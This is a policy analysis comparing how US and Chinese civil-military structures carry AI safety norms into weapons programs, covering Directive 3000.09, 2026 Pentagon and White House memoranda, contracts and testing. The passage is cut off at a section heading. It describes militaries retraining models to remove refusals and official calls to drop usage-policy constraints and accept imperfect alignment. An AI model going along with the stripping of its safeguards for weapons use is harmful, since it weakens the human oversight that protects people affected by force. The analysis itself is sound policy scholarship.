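# How civil-military fusion structures in China and the United States shape which AI safety norms reach weapons programs

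## The organizations, the contracts and the safety norms at issue

China and the United States both build part of their military AI out of civilian technology. China's leaders call their policy of joining the civilian and military sectors "military-civil fusion." The United States has no single name for its approach, which relies on offices, university laboratories and contract types that tie firms and researchers to the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Makers of commercial AI limit what customers may do with a model, train it to decline some requests, test it before release and monitor its behavior afterwards. Only some of these safety practices carry over into weapons programs.

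Suppose two military units each want a language model that reads surveillance reports and suggests which sites to look at first. One of them downloads an open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without its maker, and installs it on a server with no internet connection. The license, included as a text file, may well forbid this use, but the maker has no way to detect the violation. The model's trained refusals of certain requests are stored in the parameters, so they remain until the unit retrains the model to remove them. The maker doesn't see the model's failures, and the unit gets fixes only if it downloads the next version.

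The other unit signs a contract with the model's maker, so the two can negotiate terms. The maker can ask for clauses that rule out certain uses, send engineers, share test results and, if the network allows it, monitor the model at work and replace it when it goes wrong. But the military can insist on a clause that permits any lawful use, and the maker can agree to train away refusals that a downloaded copy would have kept, at least at first. Such contracts are becoming common in the United States. In May, the Pentagon's technology chief told a House subcommittee that the department had just announced agreements with eight American companies to supply AI for its Secret and Top Secret networks (Michael 2026, *Science and Technology Posture*).

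Even a willing supplier with every contractual right to fix its model may be able to do little if it cannot access the model. Beck and Plumb (2025), in *DIU and CDAO*, describe Navy mine-hunting underwater drones whose image-recognition software raised false alarms when the Navy moved them to new waters. At the time, Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), founded in 2015 to buy prototypes from commercial firms, and Plumb ran the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A commercial developer would have retrained the model and released an update quickly. On the Pentagon's separated networks, staff had to fly hard drives around, and an update took six months. Tools that DIU found through a competition later cut that to a few days in an exercise.

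### Five norms and four channels

Here, a safety norm is a practice or limit meant to keep an AI system from causing unintended or illegitimate harm. Five such norms are relevant to weapons.

A *use restriction* is a supplier's rule, in a policy, license or contract, on what customers may do with its AI. A *refusal* is a model's trained behavior of declining certain requests. The two often cover the same uses, but a restriction depends on someone enforcing it, while a refusal works even on a disconnected server until someone removes it. *Human judgment over force* is the requirement that people decide, to a stated degree, when and against whom to use a weapon. The degree matters because "human involvement" can mean approving each strike or only switching on a system for an afternoon.

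*Test and evaluation* is the military's formal process for checking, before it fields a system, whether the system works safely and as intended. Commercial developers also test their systems, and the two kinds of testing can overlap. Beck and Plumb wrote that their offices expected vendors to deliver AI models with evaluation datasets for regression tests, which engineers rerun after each change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. *Supplier monitoring* is a supplier's continuing ability to see how customers use its system, update it and respond to failures.

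Safety norms can reach a weapons program through four channels: rules, contracts, people and shared methods, and the trained model itself. Rules apply to a program regardless of who supplies it, while a contract binds only one buyer and one supplier. People and shared methods carry norms less formally, as when an engineer brings a testing habit to a new employer or a program office adopts a published checklist. The model carries little more than its trained refusals of certain requests. A military unit that uses a downloaded model is almost entirely outside the contract channel, though its own military's rules still apply.

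A norm has reached a weapons program when it changes a requirement the program must meet, a test it must pass, the design of the system or the procedure by which people operate it. A speech about responsible AI or a guideline that no program office has used does not meet this standard. Refusals built into a downloaded model meet it if the military unit using the model leaves them in place and they alter what the system does. If the unit first removes them by retraining the model, it has received the norm and discarded it, which is different from never receiving it. Armed forces tested weapons long before they bought AI, so a test in an AI program is evidence that a commercial norm has spread to the military only if some part of the test came from outside the military.

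The standard is hard to apply because requirements and contract clauses only sometimes become public, and operating procedures seldom do. China publishes less of all three than the United States does.

### Military-civil fusion

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the Chinese policy to Deng Xiaoping, who introduced a strategy of civil-military integration in 1978. The strategy encouraged state-owned defense companies to make civilian and dual-use goods as well, to boost the economy and make the defense sector more efficient. More reforms followed over the next three decades, and in 2007 Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping then made the policy a pillar of defense policy and widened its purpose. Deng had wanted defense companies to help the civilian economy, but Xi wants the two sectors to strengthen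 each other, in what official language calls an "integrated national strategic system".

China's fusion policy is meant to let its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), draw on civilian technology and resources, and to bring some competition to a historically inefficient defense sector by opening military procurement to civilian bidders. McFaul and colleagues judge that the procurement reforms of the past decade have had mixed success, and they leave open whether the fusion policy is what brought newer firms into military work. Such firms have their own reasons to bid, including subsidies and margins that can be higher than in civilian markets.

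Chinese officials have used the term less often in recent years, at least in public. The reasons are unclear, but the goals for the defense sector have stayed the same, so how often officials use the term is a poor guide to whether the policy is still in effect.

Three kinds of organization supply the PLA with AI. The state-owned defense groups are the oldest and best connected, and include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and the arms maker NORINCO. The second kind is research institutions, of which the best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with close ties to the defense sector, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. The institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also do a good deal of military work. The third kind is nontraditional vendors, which McFaul and colleagues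 define as companies that do not report any state ownership. That definition relies on what companies disclose, and many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state, so it is safer to think of them as newcomers than as private firms in the American sense.

The comparison with the United States is uneven because military-civil fusion is a national strategy that many ministries, companies and universities carry out, while DIU is an office with a director and a budget. In China, the nearest equivalent to an institution linking the civilian and military sectors is the type of supplier, together with the procurement system through which the PLA reaches it. The type of supplier could matter a great deal for use restrictions in particular, because a state-owned group has little standing to forbid the state's army anything, whereas a vendor with civilian customers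 and a published policy could at least try.

### How a posted problem becomes a weapon

DIU selects companies through a competition called the Commercial Solutions Opening, which it first used in 2016. Each competition begins with a problem in some part of the armed forces, and DIU keeps staff in six combatant commands to find such problems. DIU posts a description of the problem, and companies propose solutions, most of which they have already built for other customers. DIU chooses among the proposals and negotiates a prototype agreement with one or more of the companies. The company adapts its product, and military users try it out. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award the company a production contract without further competition. West, who now directs DIU, wrote in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026) that getting from solicitation to first fielding takes months.

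Along this path, a safety norm can be added or dropped in the wording of the posted problem, during the negotiation or the trial, or in the production contract. The posted problem probably matters most, since companies write their proposals to fit it.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) operates on a modest scale. In fiscal year 2024, according to Beck's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, it posted 27 solicitations, received 2,436 proposals and awarded 81 prototype contracts worth $403.8 million, or about $5 million each. Thirteen products moved from prototype to wider military use that year, and 56 percent have done so since the office was founded. The year before, 33 solicitations drew 1,768 proposals, so the average rose from about 54 proposals per solicitation to about 90. A company facing that much competition is not in a strong position to ask for restrictions on how its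 product is used.

The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists three research lines under DIU's name, which total $743 million for fiscal 2025, $2.65 billion for 2026 and a requested $956 million for 2027. About $2.2 billion of the 2026 figure is one-time money from the 2025 reconciliation law. The same budget requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million in 2026, with nearly all of the new money outside the ordinary yearly appropriation. If Congress approves anything close to that, only a small part of the military's work on autonomy will go through DIU, whatever safety norms DIU passes on.

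The agreement that DIU signs is an *other transaction agreement*, a flexible contract that is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the thick rulebook for ordinary government purchases. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the details. Ordinary contracts come with standard terms, many of them peculiar to government, such as special cost accounting. Under an other transaction agreement the two sides start from a blank sheet and write the terms they want. The Pentagon may use one for a prototype only if at least one of four conditions holds:

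- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

The term "nontraditional" is broad enough that GAO lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion in such agreements over four years. The American label concerns a company's history of doing business with the government, whereas the Chinese label concerns its declared ownership.

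Companies and the Pentagon both like other transaction agreements. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne 2023), a law thesis that draws on a survey of AI firms and interviews with some of them, found that firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its usual contracts, and wanted terms they could negotiate and revise as the work went on. The Pentagon committed over $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, and in April the President ordered a preference for them in defense purchasing generally.

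Because the contract starts as a blank sheet, a supplier can write in a use restriction or a right to monitor that a standard contract would have had no place for. But no standard clause protects a safety norm that neither side brings up, and the side with more bargaining power may write the terms. A flexible contract does not by itself excuse a weapon from testing, because the reviews a weapon must pass depend on what the Pentagon calls its acquisition pathway, which GAO treats as separate from the form of contract.

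Two findings in the GAO report show why safety norms are hard to trace through this system. About half of the prototype money between 2021 and 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies and universities whose management organization stands between the government and the firm doing the work. The Pentagon also does not systematically track which prototypes led to production under a standard contract, although ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to make that switch. Someone who found a good safety clause in a prototype agreement could not tell from the Pentagon's contract data whether the clause still applied to the weapon that troops received.

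### University laboratories and research centers

The Pentagon also has research partners that it keeps for decades. A *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC) is a research body that an outside organization runs for the government, mostly with government money. A *university-affiliated research center* (UARC) is a university laboratory with a long-term Pentagon contract to maintain some research capability. Universities run both kinds. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, operates Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC that dates from 1951, and hosts the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, a UARC that dates from 2002. The table draws on Gallo's (2026) report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, and on the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research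 Centers*.

| | Firm with a DIU prototype | UARC | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Its owners | A university | A university or other nonprofit, for the Pentagon's centers |
| How many | No fixed number | 15 | 41, of which the Pentagon sponsors 10 |
| How work arrives | Open competition, then possible follow-on | Largely from its sponsor without competition | From its sponsor, under a staff ceiling that Congress sets |
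| May it compete for other work? | Yes | Yes, within conflict-of-interest limits | Not against private firms for federal research contracts |
| How long the tie lasts | One project at a time | Open-ended, with a review every five years | Contracts of up to five years, renewable after review |
| Is teaching part of its mission? | No | Yes | Not required |

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) may have more access to sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data than ordinary contractors. In exchange, they must stay free of conflicts of interest. Some, such as the MITRE Corporation's National Security Engineering Center, help the Pentagon write technical requirements and verify that systems perform. This lets them influence two of the stages at which a norm can be adopted, without having to sell anything.

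University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs) are more directly involved in laboratory research. Federal agencies committed $2.18 billion to them in fiscal 2024, including $1.58 billion from the Pentagon, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory alone received $1.29 billion, while the center at the University of Alaska received under $2 million. The newest UARC, Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, dates from 2023 and received $29 million.

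Official accounts differ on how closely the Pentagon oversees UARCs. Gallo, relying on an earlier GAO report, writes that a sponsor must approve each piece of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract, while a UARC's sponsor oversees policy and contracts more generally. The Department of Defense states that UARC sponsors also approve all the work. Either way, a laboratory that has depended on one sponsor's money for eighty years is unlikely to behave like a software company that can walk away from a contract. If university norms of testing and publication reach weapons programs through UARCs, they are more likely to do so through people and methods than through contract clauses.

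### The office that runs the Pentagon's AI

CDAO came out of a merger of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer and a data program called Advana. According to Beck and Plumb, in early 2025 DIU brought in commercial products, and CDAO supplied the data, computing, standards and policy that let the rest of the department use them.

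CDAO has since become a large operator in its own right. Its head, Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, described three main systems. GenAI.mil offers commercial language models to the department's staff, and had between 1.2 and 1.4 million users in May 2026, based on differing figures that Stanley and Michael gave on the same day. The War Data Platform supplies data for operations. Maven Smart System brings intelligence and targeting together on one screen, and Stanley credited it and the data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Software used this way belongs with weapons programs even though it doesn't fire weapons itself, whereas a model that drafts letters on GenAI.mil does not. CDAO can also contract with suppliers directly, and Stanley reported that it had cut the time for awarding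 an other transaction agreement from years to as little as 45 days, which may be all the time suppliers have to negotiate safety terms.

CDAO's budget is hard to determine from the official tables. The Department of War requests only $11 million for 2027 under the office's own name, but much larger sums appear under other budget lines. One line for joint command and control, which HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes as CDAO-led, would rise from $569 million to $2.1 billion. That matches the increase of more than $1.5 billion for Maven that DefenseScoop (2026) reported from the same request.

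On paper, a norm could take quite different paths through DIU, a UARC or CDAO, but one official now has authority over all three. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) to place DIU under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and to confirm that CDAO and the center that manages the Pentagon's test resources would stay there. The under secretary, currently Michael, is also the only official who can create or close a UARC.

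### Three rival explanations

The institution that connects civilian AI work to the military may determine which safety norms reach weapons programs. A firm that negotiates a contract from scratch can ask for a safety clause, a university laboratory passes on its testing habits, and a Chinese state-owned group answers to the same state as the army it supplies. If so, two programs that buy similar AI under the same leaders should end up with different norms when one buys through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the other through a university laboratory or a direct contract with an AI company. In China, programs that buy from nontraditional vendors should have different norms from those that buy from state-owned groups.

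Another answer is that political and military leaders decide, whatever the institution. If so, norms should change when the leaders do, and at about the same time everywhere. A first hint comes from DIU, whose director wrote in January 2025 of "responsible speed" and of the office's guidelines for responsible AI. In May 2026 his successor told Congress that its core mission was to "deliver high-tech lethality our military wants", and did not mention the guidelines. The office and its preferred contract had not changed. But officials write testimony to please an audience, and new wording does not show that a requirement has changed or a test has been dropped.

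The remaining possibility is that militaries keep the norms that make weapons work and drop the rest. A commander wants a drone that can tell a mine from a rock and gains nothing from a supplier's veto over missions. If so, China and the United States should look fairly similar despite their different institutions, with both keeping testing and dropping use restrictions and refusals. Either military could keep or drop human judgment over the use of force, because a human check catches errors but takes time. The same is true of supplier monitoring, because a supplier who can repair a model can usually also see what the military is doing with it.

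This last explanation is the easiest to misuse, because anyone can call a norm useful once it has survived. Usefulness therefore has to be defined in advance. A norm is useful to a military if it makes a system do what its operators intend more reliably, regardless of whom the system harms. The explanations can also overlap, since leaders design the institutions and may order whatever works. The most informative cases are those in which the explanations predict different outcomes, such as one office under two successive secretaries, or a test that made a weapon more reliable but that leaders cut anyway.

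## What US military rules require

Pentagon rules apply to a weapon no matter who supplied its software, so they reach more American programs than any of the other channels. They are also easy to change, because most are policies that the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. In 2026, Hegseth and President Trump ordered substantial changes.

### The principles of 2020

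In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, partly in response to Google employees' protests over Project Maven, an early program that used AI to analyze drone video. The principles are short:

- *Responsible*: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
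- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- *Governable*: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

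The Pentagon's AI principles bind its own staff but not its suppliers. They cover two of the five norms: test and evaluation and, loosely, human judgment. The last principle also implies monitoring of systems in service, but by the military rather than the supplier. The principles don't address suppliers' use restrictions or model refusals.

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, include a requirement to take "deliberate steps", which is so loosely worded that a program can hardly fail it. In 2023 the Pentagon ordered two of its offices to turn the principles into concrete, testable requirements, which suggests that the principles still fell short of that standard three years after their adoption. There is no waiver procedure, but program managers hardly need one when the wording is this loose. The Secretary of Defense can replace the principles at any time.

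### Which weapons count as autonomous

The principles gained some force when the Pentagon wrote them into Directive 3000.09, its main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. The directive dates from November 2012, and the current public version from January 2023. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that the revision made fairly minor clarifications. He also said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and therefore called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

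The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, had "human operator" instead of "operator". Removing "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

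A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. The weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot by itself.

The same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how a soldier uses it. It is semi-autonomous if the soldier picks out one tank on a screen for it to hit. If the soldier instead sends it into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the glossary a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group.

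The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion may be the most important for commercial AI. Targeting software such as Maven Smart System affects who gets hit, but the text doesn't make clear whether such software is part of a weapon system. If it is not, none of the directive's testing or review duties apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. A narrower proposal in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

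### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many people believe that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Pentagon officials have encouraged this belief. In June 2026, one told the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive contains no such requirement, and the phrase does not appear in it. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". A commander could satisfy the rule by setting the area, the number of hours and the kind of target, then letting the weapon choose what to attack. No operator has to watch the weapon and be able to call off an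 attack, since the glossary treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. Horowitz also said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Under the requirement, a weapon must still complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. Its controls must show trained operators what the machine is doing and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. The norm has therefore reached weapons programs as a design and training requirement, but one loose enough to permit a weapon that selects its own targets.

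### Testing

Before fielding a weapon, the service that owns it must test it under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and must look for unanticipated emergent behavior. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Any change to the system after the initial operational tests requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service must also monitor for changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests.

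The retesting resembles the regression tests that DIU and CDAO asked of commercial vendors. But engineers were retesting modified weapons long before AI, so the retesting may not have come from the commercial side.

Most of these tests check whether a weapon does what its commander intends. The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Minimizing failures means reducing them to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. A commander who cared only about hitting the right target would want nearly all of this, which fits the view that militaries keep the norms that make weapons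 work. Every such weapon also needs a separate legal review, which goes beyond these requirements.

These duties apply regardless of acquisition pathway, so fast-moving programs are not exempt. The directive also defines a weapon as fielded once it is available for operational use, even if it reached the troops as a prototype. Its coverage of earlier stages is less clear. Horowitz said the directive does not cover science and technology work, which *Breaking Defense* took to include laboratory research, pre-prototypes and field experiments. A drone that a company shows to soldiers in a DIU trial may therefore be outside the directive until someone decides to develop it formally or use it in operations.

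### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

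At the first review, the three reviewers must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimizes failures. They must also see test plans, a plan for following the 2020 principles and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that tests demonstrated human control, that a monitoring regime exists, that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly and that lawyers have finished their review.

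Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

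The exemptions from review apply only to autonomous weapons that target materiel. A weapon that selects people as targets needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it.

An approved weapon must be reviewed again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. For software, this may be the most consequential clause in the directive, because a commercial AI model can change considerably between releases. Officials must judge how much change requires a new review.

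In urgent military need, any reviewing under secretary or the vice chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review. The duties to design for human judgment, test the weapon and review its legality have no waiver procedure of their own.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The committees learn of a waiver only after the fact and cannot veto it, but the Pentagon cannot rewrite the notification requirement because it is in a statute.

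### The January 2026 memorandum

Until 2026, none of these rules addressed suppliers' restrictions on how the military could use their products. A company could ask for a restriction, and a contracting officer could accept or refuse it. Hegseth changed that on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy addressed to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026).

Under a heading about clarifying "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This order is the source of the clause, and Anthropic's refusal to accept such terms led to a court fight with the Pentagon.

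A use can violate Directive 3000.09 without necessarily breaking a law, because the directive is department policy. The military must follow the directive while it is in effect, but a supplier that agrees to any lawful use has no assurance that the Pentagon will keep the directive as it is.

Hegseth's wording is also in some tension with the principle that each AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. The two can coexist, because permitting a use is different from finding that the model works for it. But the clause removes one occasion when a buyer and seller would have had to discuss what the model is for.

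The memorandum is less clear about trained refusals. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. A refusal to help plan a strike isn't obviously ideological or untruthful. It could count as a usage-policy constraint if the maker trained the model to refuse in order to enforce its usage policy, and a contracting officer who wanted the refusal removed could read the memorandum that way.

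The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. CDAO must get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release and make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. Program managers must insist on open interfaces so that third parties can add or replace components without the main contractor's help, which also makes programs less dependent on the original supplier. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and security authorizations. He also told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system behaves as people intend.

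The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09, the 2020 principles and many of the testing rules would count as such requirements. Hegseth did not mention the directive, and it is unclear whether the board may waive the directive's duties or only the procedural rules around data, networks and purchasing. If it can waive the directive's duties, it could waive the testing duties, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. Congress might not be told, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive, and the Pentagon could argue that the board's waivers come from a different authority.

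The under secretary whom Hegseth made responsible for removing barriers is also in charge of several of them. This official is one of the three who review autonomous weapons before development, and sets standards for developmental testing under the directive. DIU and CDAO also report to the under secretary's office.

### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

President Trump backed much of this program on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

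Trump's order contains more on testing than Hegseth's. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test, evaluate, validate and verify it. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for doing so. Trump also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rules out a remote off switch but not performance monitoring by the supplier or repairs that the government approves, so the technical part of supplier monitoring could continue where the military wants it.

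A company that repeatedly violates these policies is to lose its contracts, to the extent the law permits. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as urgent operations or test and evaluation, but must report each one to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the order places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

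Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it. Trump gave only broad instructions for the update, which should respect the chain of command and be consistent with the policies on adoption, testing and supplier control.

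Until a new version appears, the public rules treat the five norms as follows.

| Norm | What the rules provide | Who must comply | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Contracts must allow any lawful use; no supplier may be able to block or disable a system | Pentagon buyers, and suppliers through their contracts | Agency heads may keep an offending supplier for up to a year |
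| Refusal | Not named; limits on "tuning" and usage policies may cover it | Pentagon buyers | The Secretary, who wrote the limits |
| Human judgment over force | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels", undefined | Armed services and commanders | No set procedure; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review that checks it |
| Test and evaluation | Realistic tests before fielding, and new tests after changes | Armed services, with central oversight | Possibly the Barrier Removal Board, except where a statute applies |
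| Supplier monitoring | No right or duty for suppliers; material changes need government approval | The military does its own monitoring | No set procedure |

Congress could put more of these requirements outside the board's control by writing them into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require the senior review by law and partly define "appropriate" judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats drafted these safeguards, and Republicans on the committee accepted them into the bill's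 base text. The same bill urges the department to use these technologies as much as it can.

The House committee's version would mostly tell the Pentagon to consider similar issues when it updates the directive. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee.

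### Fewer testers, and the argument about speed

Directive 3000.09 assigns much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the people who develop and buy weapons. The office approves operational test plans for major programs, judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standard, and decides how much retesting a changed system needs.

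In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In the same year, senators propose to give it more work on autonomous weapons.

Meanwhile, written guidance and requirements have grown, though they do not replace people who can go to a test range and report that a weapon does not work. In February 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. It gives program offices methods to follow but does not require them to do so. Congress added some duties in the defense act for 2026, including a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee on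 advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The Pentagon argues that its old processes caused delays and added little safety. Hegseth wrote that troops cannot rely on models that are months or years old while commercial ones improve so quickly, and that speed of learning will decide the race. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The argument has some merit, since faster updates would have made the Navy's mine-hunting drones safer as well as more useful.

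But separated networks caused that delay, and a shorter test would not have helped. Neither memorandum gives an example of a test that took time and found nothing. The case for removing data and network barriers is therefore much stronger than the case for treating testing as a barrier.

Critics reply that the administration removed checks without understanding their purpose. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS he worried that the Pentagon would implement policy quickly without thinking through the consequences, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the advocacy group EPIC dismisses the order's promises on civil liberties as lip service. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He expected the military to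 insist on reliable weapons whatever the new directive said, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to pass a law protecting human decisions about force.

Horowitz expects, in effect, that militaries will keep what works, and the cuts to the test office are evidence against this. Operational testing is about as useful to the military, by its own standards, as a safety norm can be, yet Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees it. This looks more like a leader's choice than a military need. However, the armed services still run their own tests, and staff numbers do not measure how many tests they have dropped, if any.

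### How little is known about the reviews

The senior review is the most demanding procedure in these rules, but it seems to have gone unused for its first six years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The services may have had no weapon autonomous enough to qualify, or the exemptions may have covered the ones they had. Ship defenses that shoot down missiles, for instance, are the standard example of an autonomous weapon and need no review. Another possibility is that program managers kept operators selecting the targets so that their weapons would count as semi-autonomous, in which case the rule influenced weapon design even though it was never applied.

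After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped answering the question, and its spokespeople told DefenseScoop that they could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. One senior official said the department had started using the new process but the details were classified. Congress has required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons since the defense act for 2025, and a year later it required those reports to cover legal reviews too, so some members and their staff presumably know more.

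The texts are also a poor guide to how weapons are used in practice. Commanders must use an autonomous weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. But whether an operator exercises an appropriate level of judgment over forty targets on a screen, with a few seconds for each, depends on training, workload and orders that the Pentagon rarely publishes. The official who told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human in the loop may have been describing what units do, which could be stricter than the rule, or may not have known what the rule requires.

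## What Chinese rules and military writing say

A Chinese company must follow detailed safety rules when it offers a chatbot to the public, but almost none of those rules apply when it builds a model for the PLA. The PLA presumably has its own rules for such purchases, but it publishes few of them, so outsiders must infer its view of AI safety from diplomatic papers, technical journals and the army's newspaper.

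### Where the civilian rules stop

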